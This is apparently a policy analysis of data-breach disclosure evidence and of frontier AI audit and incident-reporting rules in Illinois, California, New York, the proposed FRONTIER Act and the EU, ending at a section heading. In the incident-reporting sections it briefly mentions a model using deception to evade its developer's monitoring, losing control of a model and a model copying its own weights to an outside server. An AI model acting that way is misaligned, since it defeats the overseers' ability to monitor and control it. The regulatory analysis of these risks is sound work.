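The best-known estimate of how breach disclosure laws affect identity theft comes from *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011). American states adopted these laws at different times, so the researchers could compare changes in identity theft in states that had just adopted one with changes in states that had not. They used complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 and controlled for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. They estimated that adoption reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average.

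This effect is modest and fragile. An early version of the paper, with data only to 2006, found no statistically significant reduction. Complaints are also an imperfect measure. Many victims never complain, and a breach notice may prompt people to look for fraud and report it, which would make the laws appear less effective than they are.

Later studies mostly support a small benefit. Bisogni and Asghari (2020), in *More Than a Suspect*, studied breaches and identity theft from 2005 to 2017 with a different statistical method and again found that the laws slightly reduce identity theft. Kesari (2023), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, tested which provisions matter by comparing each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of states that had not yet adopted it. Requiring companies to notify only consumers had little effect, but requiring them to notify a state regulator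 as well reduced reports of identity theft by about 10%. Laws that made companies report even low-risk breaches were followed by a rise of about 4% in identity theft reports.

Kesari's result for regulators is the most relevant to AI, since reports of stolen weights would go mainly to an authority. It also supports setting some threshold of seriousness for reporting. But the outcome in all three studies is identity theft, which people can partly prevent by freezing their credit after a warning, whereas nobody can recall a copied model. Any benefit would have to come from a faster official response, or from companies taking more care because they would have to admit a theft. There is some evidence that companies do take more care. In 2007, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley interviewed a small group of chief security officers, who credited notification laws with prompting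 tighter access controls and more encryption.

These laws can only help if companies file the reports. The security company Redscan analysed 182 breach reports that British organisations had filed in the year before the GDPR took effect, when most faced no 72-hour limit. On average, they reported 21 days after discovering the breach. Delays continued under the GDPR. In 2021, the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

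Unreported breaches are harder to count, because usually only the company that kept quiet knows about them. In 2022, however, the FBI secretly gained access to the network of Hive, a ransomware gang, and could see who its victims were. The FBI's director said the following January that only about 20% of them had contacted law enforcement. The figure shows how little voluntary reporting can reveal, but it doesn't measure how often companies break the law, because many of the victims had no legal duty to report. In a 2023 survey by Bitdefender, 30% of IT and security professionals admitted having kept quiet about a breach they knew they should have reported. Bitdefender sells security products and so has an interest in alarming results, but people seldom have reason to invent this kind of confession.

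### Uber and the proof of concealment

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber that they had copied data on about 57 million passengers and drivers, including some 600,000 driver's licence numbers. The FTC was already investigating an earlier breach at Uber. Joseph Sullivan, the company's chief security officer, had testified in that investigation ten days before he learned of the new breach.

Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find and report security flaws. The hackers signed agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. Uber told neither the FTC nor the drivers. When a new chief executive asked about the incident in 2017, Sullivan edited his team's summary to remove details of what the hackers had taken. The new management investigated further and disclosed the breach that November, a year late.

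Uber paid $148 million in 2018 to settle claims by all fifty states and the District of Columbia. Prosecutors charged Sullivan under two older criminal laws instead of a breach-notification law. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a serious crime and actively hiding it from the authorities. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal he argued that the agreements had authorized the hackers' access after the fact, so there was no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in March 2025 and upheld both convictions.

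The prosecution had unusually good evidence: a false written statement, an edited summary, and testimony from a company lawyer to whom prosecutors had granted immunity. There was also a pending investigation to obstruct. If managers at an AI developer learned of a weights theft and merely said nothing, prosecutors would have none of this, and silence alone is not misprision. If the managers paid the thief to sign a false statement, they might commit misprision even where no breach law required a report.

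### SolarWinds and the proof of misleading statements

SolarWinds, an American software company, disclosed in December 2020 that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to one of its products. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. The US government attributed the attack to Russian intelligence. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for misleading investors before and after the attack.

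A federal judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024. The SEC had argued that the company's first announcement left out earlier signs of the attack at customers, but the judge found that the announcement, made within days of the discovery, conveyed how serious the attack was. He also rejected the SEC's argument that weak cybersecurity was a failure of "accounting controls", which he read as concerning financial records. This reasoning makes it hard to punish a company for a hurried first report that proves incomplete.

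The judge allowed one group of fraud claims to proceed. They concerned a statement on SolarWinds' website that described strong password rules and limits on employees' access. The SEC quoted internal messages and presentations that described serious weaknesses in both. The SEC dropped the whole case in November 2025, before any court decided whether the claims were true. SolarWinds paid no penalty, and the SEC cannot sue again on the same claims. An AI developer that publishes a frontier AI framework makes a similar public statement about its security, and anyone who wanted to prove that statement false would need similar internal records.

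The SEC had more success with four companies that attackers breached in the same campaign. All four settled in October 2024 without admitting or denying wrongdoing. The email security company Mimecast, which paid $990,000, had disclosed that attackers took some of its source code. The SEC said it had played down the theft by leaving out what kind of code they took. Stolen source code is probably the closest precedent for stolen model weights. The SEC could act because Mimecast was then a listed company and had chosen to describe the theft to investors.

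## Which rules require frontier AI developers to be audited?

Proving SolarWinds' security statement false required records from inside the company. An audit requirement lets an outsider read such records regularly, without waiting for a lawsuit. As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier AI developers to let an auditor examine their safety frameworks or how they protect their model weights. Illinois has enacted such a requirement, which starts in 2028, and a broader bill is pending in Congress. The European Union relies on officials who can demand information and on a code of practice that developers can choose to sign.

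### The Illinois audit

The Illinois act had support from both parties. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes in May of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the act closely resembles the frontier AI laws of California and New York apart from its audit requirement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* finds no equivalent requirement in either state.

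The $500 million threshold applies to gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including that of affiliates, so a small AI subsidiary of a large group qualifies if it has trained or begun training a frontier model. A company that first exceeds the threshold after 2028 has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

In Illinois, the duties to publish a frontier AI framework and to have it audited both begin on 1 January 2028. The text that the General Assembly passed requires a developer to retain an auditor every year, but it sets no deadline for finishing the audit and does not define the period an audit must cover. The first reports could therefore arrive in late 2028 or afterwards. Auditors should have frameworks to review by then, since California has required them since January 2026.

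The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks and transparency, not only the framework. The auditor has to consider whether the framework addresses all ten required topics, whether the developer follows it, and whether the developer published a transparency report with each new model. The same section prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework. An Illinois auditor would therefore compare the developer's public claims with its internal practice, as the SEC tried to do in its court case against SolarWinds.

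The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. The definition includes risks from how a developer stores a model, so poor protection of the weights can count if a thief could use them to cause such an incident.

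Under the security requirement, the framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased" model weights, and the word "unreleased" could create a loophole. A company might argue that it has released a model once customers can use it through a website, even though nobody outside the company has the weights. That reading would exclude the most widely used models from this part of the audit, which the legislature almost certainly did not intend. The federal bill avoids the problem by referring to "nonpublic" weights.

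#### The auditor

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The act does not separately require expertise in computer security. A developer could therefore hire a firm that is good at testing whether a chatbot will help build a weapon but poor at finding an account with too much access, if the firm can show competence in some other way.

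Audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to detailed standards from professional bodies. Frontier AI has no equally settled standards, so the first auditors will have to choose many of their own tests.

Under the Illinois act, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the audit's result. Unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, the Illinois act does not limit related services or the length of the relationship. It also does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that earns consulting fees from the developer would break the rule.

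#### Access and the report

The auditor gets "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. An access log would presumably count as material. But the act does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or examine live systems, and the developer may insist on review at its own offices and forbid copying or even note-taking. An auditor who sees only documents the company has produced will find it hard to tell whether a log is complete.

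Besides the findings on compliance and internal controls, the report must explain the audit method and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must name the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. If the auditor finds a material deviation, the report has to give the reason for it and may recommend improvements.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the redactions. Almost all details of how a company protects its weights are sensitive, so the public version may reveal little about weight security, which matters most here.

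The audit provision also entitles officials who ask for the report only to a redacted version. The drafters evidently expected some officials to get an unredacted one, though, because the act exempts "any unredacted version" in officials' possession from public-records requests.

The developer must keep an unredacted copy of the auditor's report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. If a theft is discovered years later, investigators could check what the auditor had found. The act does not require the auditor to keep a copy, and the developer can forbid the auditor to retain materials, so the company under investigation may hold the only complete record.

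A federal audit could eventually replace the Illinois one. The state agency may designate a federal law that developers can comply with instead, if that law's audits are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. The federal audits would have to cover reporting of critical safety incidents, even though the Illinois audit does not.

### The compliance audit in the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists four more sponsors from both parties and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees that day. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

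Section 4(c) would require an annual compliance audit of every large frontier developer. Unlike the Illinois act, the bill defines a large developer as one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. A start-up that has spent $2 billion on training and earned $100 million would need an audit under the federal bill but not under the Illinois act. The duty would begin one year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

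The U.S. House of Representatives text shares much of its wording with the Illinois text, including the rules on competence, financial interests and payment. But the House text gives the auditor timely access to "records, personnel, systems" as well as materials. An auditor could ask an engineer to show who can open the weights file, instead of relying on a policy document.

The federal audit would be narrower, though, checking only whether the developer complied with its own framework. The bill directs a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, to set minimum requirements for frameworks, which could rule out the weakest ones. But section 4(c) does not require the auditor to check the framework against those requirements. In Illinois, by contrast, it is a violation for a framework to omit a required topic, and the audit covers this.

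The bill is also unclear about whether officials would receive a redacted or unredacted audit report. Section 4(c) has the developer send the Under Secretary a redacted report, but Section 4(f) requires it to send an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted, which would seem to include that report. In a statement on Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes audits of AI companies, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked for clarification of some of its auditing provisions.

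### What an adequacy assessment would add

The Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* describes an earlier version of the federal proposal, in which a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) would check whether a large developer followed its framework and also judge whether the framework was adequate. The July bill separates these tasks. An ordinary auditor can do the compliance audit. Section 5 reserves the adequacy assessment for licensed IVOs and requires it only of very large developers.

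For example, suppose a developer faithfully follows a weak framework, in which it promises to review once a year which accounts can read the model weights and to keep access logs for thirty days. Its staff complete the review every February. In March, a contractor receives access for a repair, and nobody removes it afterwards.

A compliance auditor would confirm that the February review took place and that the logs go back thirty days, and would correctly report that the developer had complied. But the contractor's account could still read the weights until the next February, and if someone used it to copy them, the log entry would disappear within a month.

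An IVO would examine the same facts and ask whether one review a year is enough for a file this valuable, and whether thirty days is long enough to investigate a theft. It could report a "material weakness" and recommend monthly reviews and longer retention, even though the developer had kept every promise. It would also have to consider the risks from the developer's internal use of its models, which begin before any customer has access.

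The IVO would report at least every six months, and more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit or redact the findings first. The IVO would have to describe any material limit on its access. The Under Secretary and the attorney general could demand unredacted supporting material.

After receiving a report, the developer would have 14 days to tell the IVO in writing how it intends to carry out the recommendations. The IVO would then have 7 days to give its opinion on whether those steps are adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary that opinion, a summary of the findings, and its current framework. It would also have to publish a redacted report.

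The Under Secretary could order an assessment outside the regular schedule after a critical safety incident, including unauthorized access to weights. If new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. If the IVO concluded that inadequate safeguards created an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

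When the danger is less immediate, Section 5 itself requires the developer only to respond to the IVO's recommendations, not to adopt them. The IVO must then judge the response, but a company that declined to shorten its review cycle would mainly face an unfavourable opinion on file. The bill also instructs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those rules could go further.

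Because the bill's test weighs a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk, a very useful model could pass with weaker security than a less useful one, although a stolen copy of either might do the same damage. An IVO could prevent this by requiring basic security for every model, but it would need to include that requirement in the methods it submits for its licence.

All of this could take years to begin. A very large developer would have a year to retain an IVO after the Under Secretary first licenses one with capacity to take on the work. If Congress passed the bill in June 2027, the licensing rules would be due that December. If the first such IVO were licensed in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029. The duty would never begin if no suitable organization obtained a licence, but the compliance audit does not depend on licensing.

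### Trahan's November revision

Trahan released a section-by-section summary of her revised bill on 19 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the revision would also require developers to disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing much of the work of creating their successors.

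Section 5 of the July bill already covers risks from a very large developer's internal use of its models, and an IVO could reasonably examine AI-run research under that section. An explicit requirement would prevent a developer from disputing the IVO's authority to do so. It might also apply to smaller companies, depending on which tier of developers Trahan chooses. Without the full text, it is unclear whether the compliance auditor or the IVO would conduct the review, and what either would measure.

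Obernolte had not agreed to the changes as of 1 December. Lau and colleagues also note that Democrats won control of both houses in November, which improves Trahan's chances of advancing her version in the new Congress without him.

### The European Union: official powers and a signed code

The EU's AI Act does not require developers to hire an auditor. Under the Act, the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026, which it exercises through its AI Office. The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 requires the developers of these models to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, so the Commission's powers cover the protection of weights.

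Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that the Act requires a developer to keep and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A panel of independent scientists that advises the office can also ask the Commission to request information on the panel's behalf.

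Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient to assess compliance, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from the scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including its source code. The authority rather than the company chooses the examiner, as in British skilled-person reviews of financial firms.

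Officials choose whether to use these powers, so a developer might go years without an evaluation, while an Illinois developer will have an audit every year. Article 92 is also designed for examining models, so to find out who copied a weights file, the AI Office would do better to demand the access log under Article 91. Neither article gives officials the right to enter a developer's premises, which data protection authorities have.

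Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice accept more regular checks, including the outside model evaluations in its Safety and Security chapter. They can skip these evaluations if the model is similarly safe to one that has already gone through the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but it also weakens the requirement.

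The chapter has each signatory name the kinds of attackers it intends its security to withstand and adopt measures to match. It lists several ways to test those measures, including independent outside reviews, simulated attacks, and rewards for people who report flaws. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, so an outside security review is a weaker requirement than the outside model evaluation. The signatory generally includes any outside reports in its own report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows.

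The Code also requires signatories to assess their own frameworks at least once a year. They must consider both whether they followed the framework and whether it is still adequate. The FRONTIER Act would have outsiders assess both. Under the Code, a developer that faithfully follows a weak framework would have to judge for itself whether the framework is adequate, though the AI Office can challenge its conclusion.

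Signing the Code is voluntary. In 2025, Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only this chapter. Both must still comply with the AI Act, and the Commission can use its powers over developers that have not signed.

### The audit clauses that California and New York dropped

The Illinois audit requirement draws on California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. That bill would have required annual compliance audits from 2026, with access to unredacted materials and a detailed assessment of internal controls. Illinois reused some of its language almost unchanged, including the phrase "designation and empowerment of senior personnel". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models for their size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings, and he did not focus on the audits.

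Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a narrower bill focused on transparency. The July version would still have required annual audits, starting in 2030, of whether large developers had followed their own safety protocols. Legislators deleted that clause in early September, a few weeks before Newsom signed the bill. TechCrunch reported at the time that technology companies had fought audit requirements in earlier bills as too burdensome. Wiener also needed the signature of Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill.

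New York legislators also removed an audit requirement from their Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act before passing it in June 2025. The bill, as first introduced that year, required large developers to retain an independent auditor every year. The reason for the removal is less well documented than in California. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought its text close to SB 53.

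California kept a weaker substitute for an audit requirement, and Illinois also adopted it. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must disclose with each new model the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can satisfy the disclosure rule by truthfully reporting very little involvement. Two newer California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, concern the auditors themselves.

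It is too early to tell whether other states will follow Illinois. According to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Utah representative Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and protection for employees who disclose problems. Keith does not list an audit among the bill's requirements.

### The White House accord

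On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord.

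The accord covers several of the most important developers more than a year before the Illinois audits begin. But it is voluntary, and although Trump called it "morally binding", no court can enforce it. A company that falsely claimed in public to have an auditor could face an FTC case for deceiving consumers, but quietly letting the arrangement lapse would break no law until a statute such as the Illinois act applied.

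### The rules compared

The table shows each rule's status in December 2026.

| Status | Rule | Developers covered | Outside check | Frequency | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enacted, audits from 1 January 2028 | Illinois act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Compliance audit by a firm the developer hires | Every year | Redacted report |
| Enacted, in force | California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | None required; developers disclose their use of outsiders | With each new model | Published disclosures |
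| Enacted, in force from 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | None required | – | No audit report |
| Enacted, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | Providers of general-purpose models | Information requests and model evaluations by the AI Office or its experts | When the Commission decides | The information or model access they request |
| Proposed | FRONTIER Act, section 4(c) | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Audit of compliance with the developer's framework | Every year | Redacted report; apparently also an unredacted copy |
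| Proposed | FRONTIER Act, section 5 | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Adequacy assessment by a licensed IVO | At least every six months | Full report, at the same time as the developer |
| Proposed, full text unpublished | Trahan's revision | Not yet clear | Adds audits of recursive self-improvement | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |
| Voluntary to sign | EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Outside model evaluations, with exceptions; outside security reviews as one option | Tied to new models and continuing risk assessment | The developer's report, with available outside reports |
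| Voluntary | White House accord | Six signatory companies | External auditor | No legally binding schedule | No legal right to a report |

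## When must an AI developer report access to its model weights?

California, New York and Illinois have enacted incident-reporting duties for frontier developers, separate from any audit. But in all three states, a developer has to report the theft of its weights only if the theft leads to a death or an injury. The EU's Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report stolen weights, whether or not anyone has been harmed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would also require a report regardless of harm, within 72 hours.

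### What counts as an incident

AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a critical safety incident with the same injury condition as the act that the Illinois General Assembly passed. The condition comes after a list of three acts, which are unauthorized access to the weights, their modification and their exfiltration, so it applies to all three. Kodama and Chen read the condition the same way in their guide for AI companies' staff.

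The amended definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's wording. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the California, New York and Illinois laws are in effect a national standard, because developers operate in all three states. If so, the injury condition is part of that standard.

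New York's legislature had originally passed a broader bill in June 2025, which required developers to report a "safety incident". The law firm Willkie (2025) describes this as either actual critical harm or an event that provides "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The bill listed theft of model weights and unauthorized access to them among such events. eWeek's *AI Accountability Takes Center Stage as New York Approves RAISE Act* noted that breaches by outside attackers could count as safety incidents.

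Governor Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with text almost identical to California's, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and legislators won back a few stricter provisions. The final act gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, but it uses California's definition of a reportable incident, so a theft of weights alone doesn't start the deadline.

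The version of the FRONTIER Act that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July covers the same four kinds of incident but drops the injury condition from two of them.

| Event | California, New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized | Yes | Yes |
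| Loss of control of a model | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model's use of deceptive techniques to get around its developer's controls or monitoring | If it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Same |

Financial damage does not satisfy the injury condition. If a gang used a stolen model to break into banks and took $5 billion without hurting anyone, the developer would still not have to report the theft of the weights in any of the three states. The states' definition of catastrophic risk includes property losses above $1 billion, but a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, and here the gang directs the model. The federal definition comes closer to covering this case because it also includes help with cyber weapons, if that help is not publicly available.

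A developer might have to report that a model copied its own weights to an outside server, even where it would not have to report a person stealing them. All three states would require a report if the model used deception to get past its developer's monitoring and this showed a materially increased catastrophic risk, even if nobody was injured.

### A confirmed theft with no injuries

Suppose an intruder copies the complete weights of a frontier model, the developer confirms the theft on 1 March 2027, and nobody has been injured. The developer is large and operates in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. California's reporting duty has applied since January 2026. The New York and Illinois duties both begin on 1 January 2027, because the Illinois act takes effect that day and postpones only its framework and audit requirements until 2028.

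The developer would not have to report the theft to any of the three states. If the theft had led to an injury, the developer would have 15 days from "discovering" the incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires developers to report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours, the same deadline as in Illinois. California and New York require the same brief details as Illinois, and the reporting forms in all three states must also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model.

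The separate 24-hour duty probably wouldn't apply either. It arises when a developer discovers that "a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk" of death or serious injury. Read literally, this requires that a critical safety incident has already occurred, and a theft of weights becomes one only after an injury. If the developer learned on 2 March that the thief was preparing an attack with the stolen model, it might still have no duty under these laws to warn anyone. The rule therefore seems not to cover the kind of emergency that stolen weights are most likely to cause. A court might avoid such an odd result, and a sensible company would call the FBI anyway.

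A developer can, however, create a reporting duty for itself. California and New York require large developers to comply with their own published frameworks, and Illinois will from 2028. If a framework promised to tell the government about any theft of weights, the developer could face a penalty for not reporting one. A competitor without that promise in its framework could leave a similar theft unreported, as long as it made no misleading public statements about how it manages catastrophic risk.

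If the FRONTIER Act were in force with its July wording, the developer would have to report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security by 4 March at the latest. As in Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, which may be well before it confirms the theft. If it had such facts on 27 February, the report would be due on 2 March. The report would have to give the date, explain why the event qualifies and state whether it involved internal use. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation. If the theft posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would also have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

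State attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports. California's attorney general might then learn of a theft that California law did not require the developer to report. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the codified SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rule instead, but breaking it would also violate California law.

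All these state and federal duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. But the state penalties for not reporting apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that concealed a reportable incident would break the law without risking those penalties. The federal bill would impose a penalty on any frontier developer of up to $1 million for each day of a violation.

#### The same theft in the European Union

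Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines, which Kodama and Chen list as two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Exfiltration of model weights counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, so signatories have five days to report it.

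In this case, a signatory would have to report to the AI Office by 6 March. It would then have to send updates at least every four weeks until it resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports would have to cover the root cause, the chain of events, any patterns it had detected through monitoring, and the corrective measures it had taken or recommended. It would have to keep the documentation for at least five years.

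It is hard to tell when a theft of weights is resolved, since the thief may keep the copy indefinitely. The AI Office could reasonably treat the incident as over once the developer has blocked the intruder's route and finished its investigation, but the stolen copy would still be dangerous after the last report.

A developer that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, could argue that it need not report the theft. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, serious damage to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure. A theft that has not yet led to any of these does not clearly qualify. The Commission could respond that the act also requires adequate cybersecurity, and that the Commission needs to know when that security fails. According to Kodama and Chen, official guidance suggests that developers outside the Code compare their measures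 with the Code and explain any gaps. Under that guidance, Meta would have to justify not reporting stolen weights.

### When the developer only suspects a theft

Suppose that on 1 March the developer knows only that a storage server sent two terabytes to an unfamiliar address overnight. The server can read the weights, but the transfer may have been a misdirected backup. The developer has good reason to suspect a theft but cannot yet say that one probably happened.

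Under the FRONTIER Act, suspicion alone would not start the 72-hour reporting period. The bill requires reasonable belief, which American courts generally treat as a stronger standard than reasonable suspicion. If engineers found on 3 March that a contractor's account had opened the weights file just before the transfer, the developer would probably have enough for a reasonable belief, and its report would be due on 6 March. Waiting for a forensic team to confirm the theft on 10 March would make the report late. The deadline depends on the facts the company has learned, so managers could not postpone it by refusing to draw the obvious conclusion.

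New York's act is less clear about when its 72 hours begin. They run from a "determination" that an incident has occurred or from facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, and the act does not specify which date controls if they differ. The reasonable belief will nearly always come first, so the reference to a determination either adds nothing or gives a company with a slow investigation an excuse to report late. California's "discovering" could favour the company even more, since a developer might argue that it had discovered nothing until it was sure. These differences would matter only after an injury, when the developer would also need grounds to believe that the theft had caused the injury.

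The EU Code's five-day reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware. If the AI Office required reasonable certainty, as the GDPR guidance does, a suspicion alone would not start the period.

The table gives the results for both versions of the case. It leaves out duties under general breach laws, which could apply if, for example, the intruder also took personal data.

| Rule | Theft confirmed on 1 March | Reasonable suspicion only | Who receives a required report | What the report must contain |
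|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No report due | No report due | Office of Emergency Services | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use |
| New York RAISE Act | No report due | No report due | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| Illinois act | No report due | No report due | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Same as California |
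| FRONTIER Act, if enacted with its July text | Due by 4 March at the latest | Not yet; due 72 hours after the facts support a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce; state attorneys general who opt in | Date, reasons it qualifies, any link to internal use, anything regulations add |
| EU Code, for signatories | Due by 6 March | Probably not yet | AI Office | Chain of events, root cause and corrective measures, over several reports |
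| EU AI Act, for developers outside the Code | Disputable | Probably not yet | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | Relevant information about the incident and possible corrective measures |

Trahan's November revision could change the federal row, since it is not yet clear whether the revision keeps the July definition of an incident. A developer could meet the reported duty to disclose recursive self-improvement without telling officials that someone had stolen its weights.

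Congress could also address incident reporting in a separate law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes reporting duties in the draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, where they were one part of a much larger package. PYMNTS reported that Moran proposed a separate bill for AI incident reporting, in the hope of attracting bipartisan support more easily.

### Should the duty wait for an injury?

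The best argument for the injury condition is that unauthorized access is often trivial. For example, an engineer might move to another team, keep her old permissions, and open a weights file to check a setting. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer might have to report this within 72 hours, because the bill has no test of seriousness for access to weights. Such events could be common, since a large developer keeps many copies and intermediate versions of its models. The bill requires the Under Secretary to review every report, so a new office could spend much of its time on cases like this. Kesari's results on low-risk consumer breaches also support this argument.

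The condition also keeps sensitive information out of government files. A prompt report may describe a weakness the developer has not yet fixed, and an intruder in the agency's systems could learn of it. Even knowing that a theft had occurred could help a foreign intelligence service looking for the thief's copy. This concern is weaker under the state laws because their reports need only a short description, so a developer could report that someone had copied its weights without explaining how.

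The main objection is that the harm from stolen weights is likely to happen later and somewhere else. Suppose the thief sells the copy, and in June a buyer uses it to attack a hospital's computers and a patient dies. Investigators do not connect the attack to the stolen model until 20 September. New York and Illinois would require a report by 23 September and California by 5 October, about seven months after the developer confirmed the theft. If they had been told in March, police could have looked for the thief before the sale, and security agencies could have warned hospitals about what the model can do. By September, the report would mostly help them understand the patient's death.

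Even that report might never come, because the developer cannot see how anyone uses the stolen copy, and the hospital may have no way to tell which model the attackers used. The developer could also dispute whether the theft "results in" a death when a criminal later chooses to misuse the weights. New York's act expressly preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm.

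The condition also fits poorly with the legislatures' stated aims. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature called timely reports essential to keep authorities "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". New York's amended act has almost the same finding. A California State Assembly analysis described the purpose as ensuring that officials track "severe or high-risk events" and deal with them in time. The theft of a frontier model's weights is plainly a high-risk event, even if it has not harmed anyone.

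Legislatures can screen out trivial events without waiting for an injury. New York's original bill did so by requiring evidence of increased risk, and California's vetoed SB 1047 used a similar test. The EU Code limits its five-day reporting duty to serious breaches. A law could also require a report whenever someone copies a usable set of weights out of the developer's systems, and apply a seriousness test only to lesser access. There is little reason to wait once weights have been copied, because the developer cannot undo the theft and a report's main benefit is early warning. Some threshold makes sense for lesser incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong file.

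### What the receiving agencies have built

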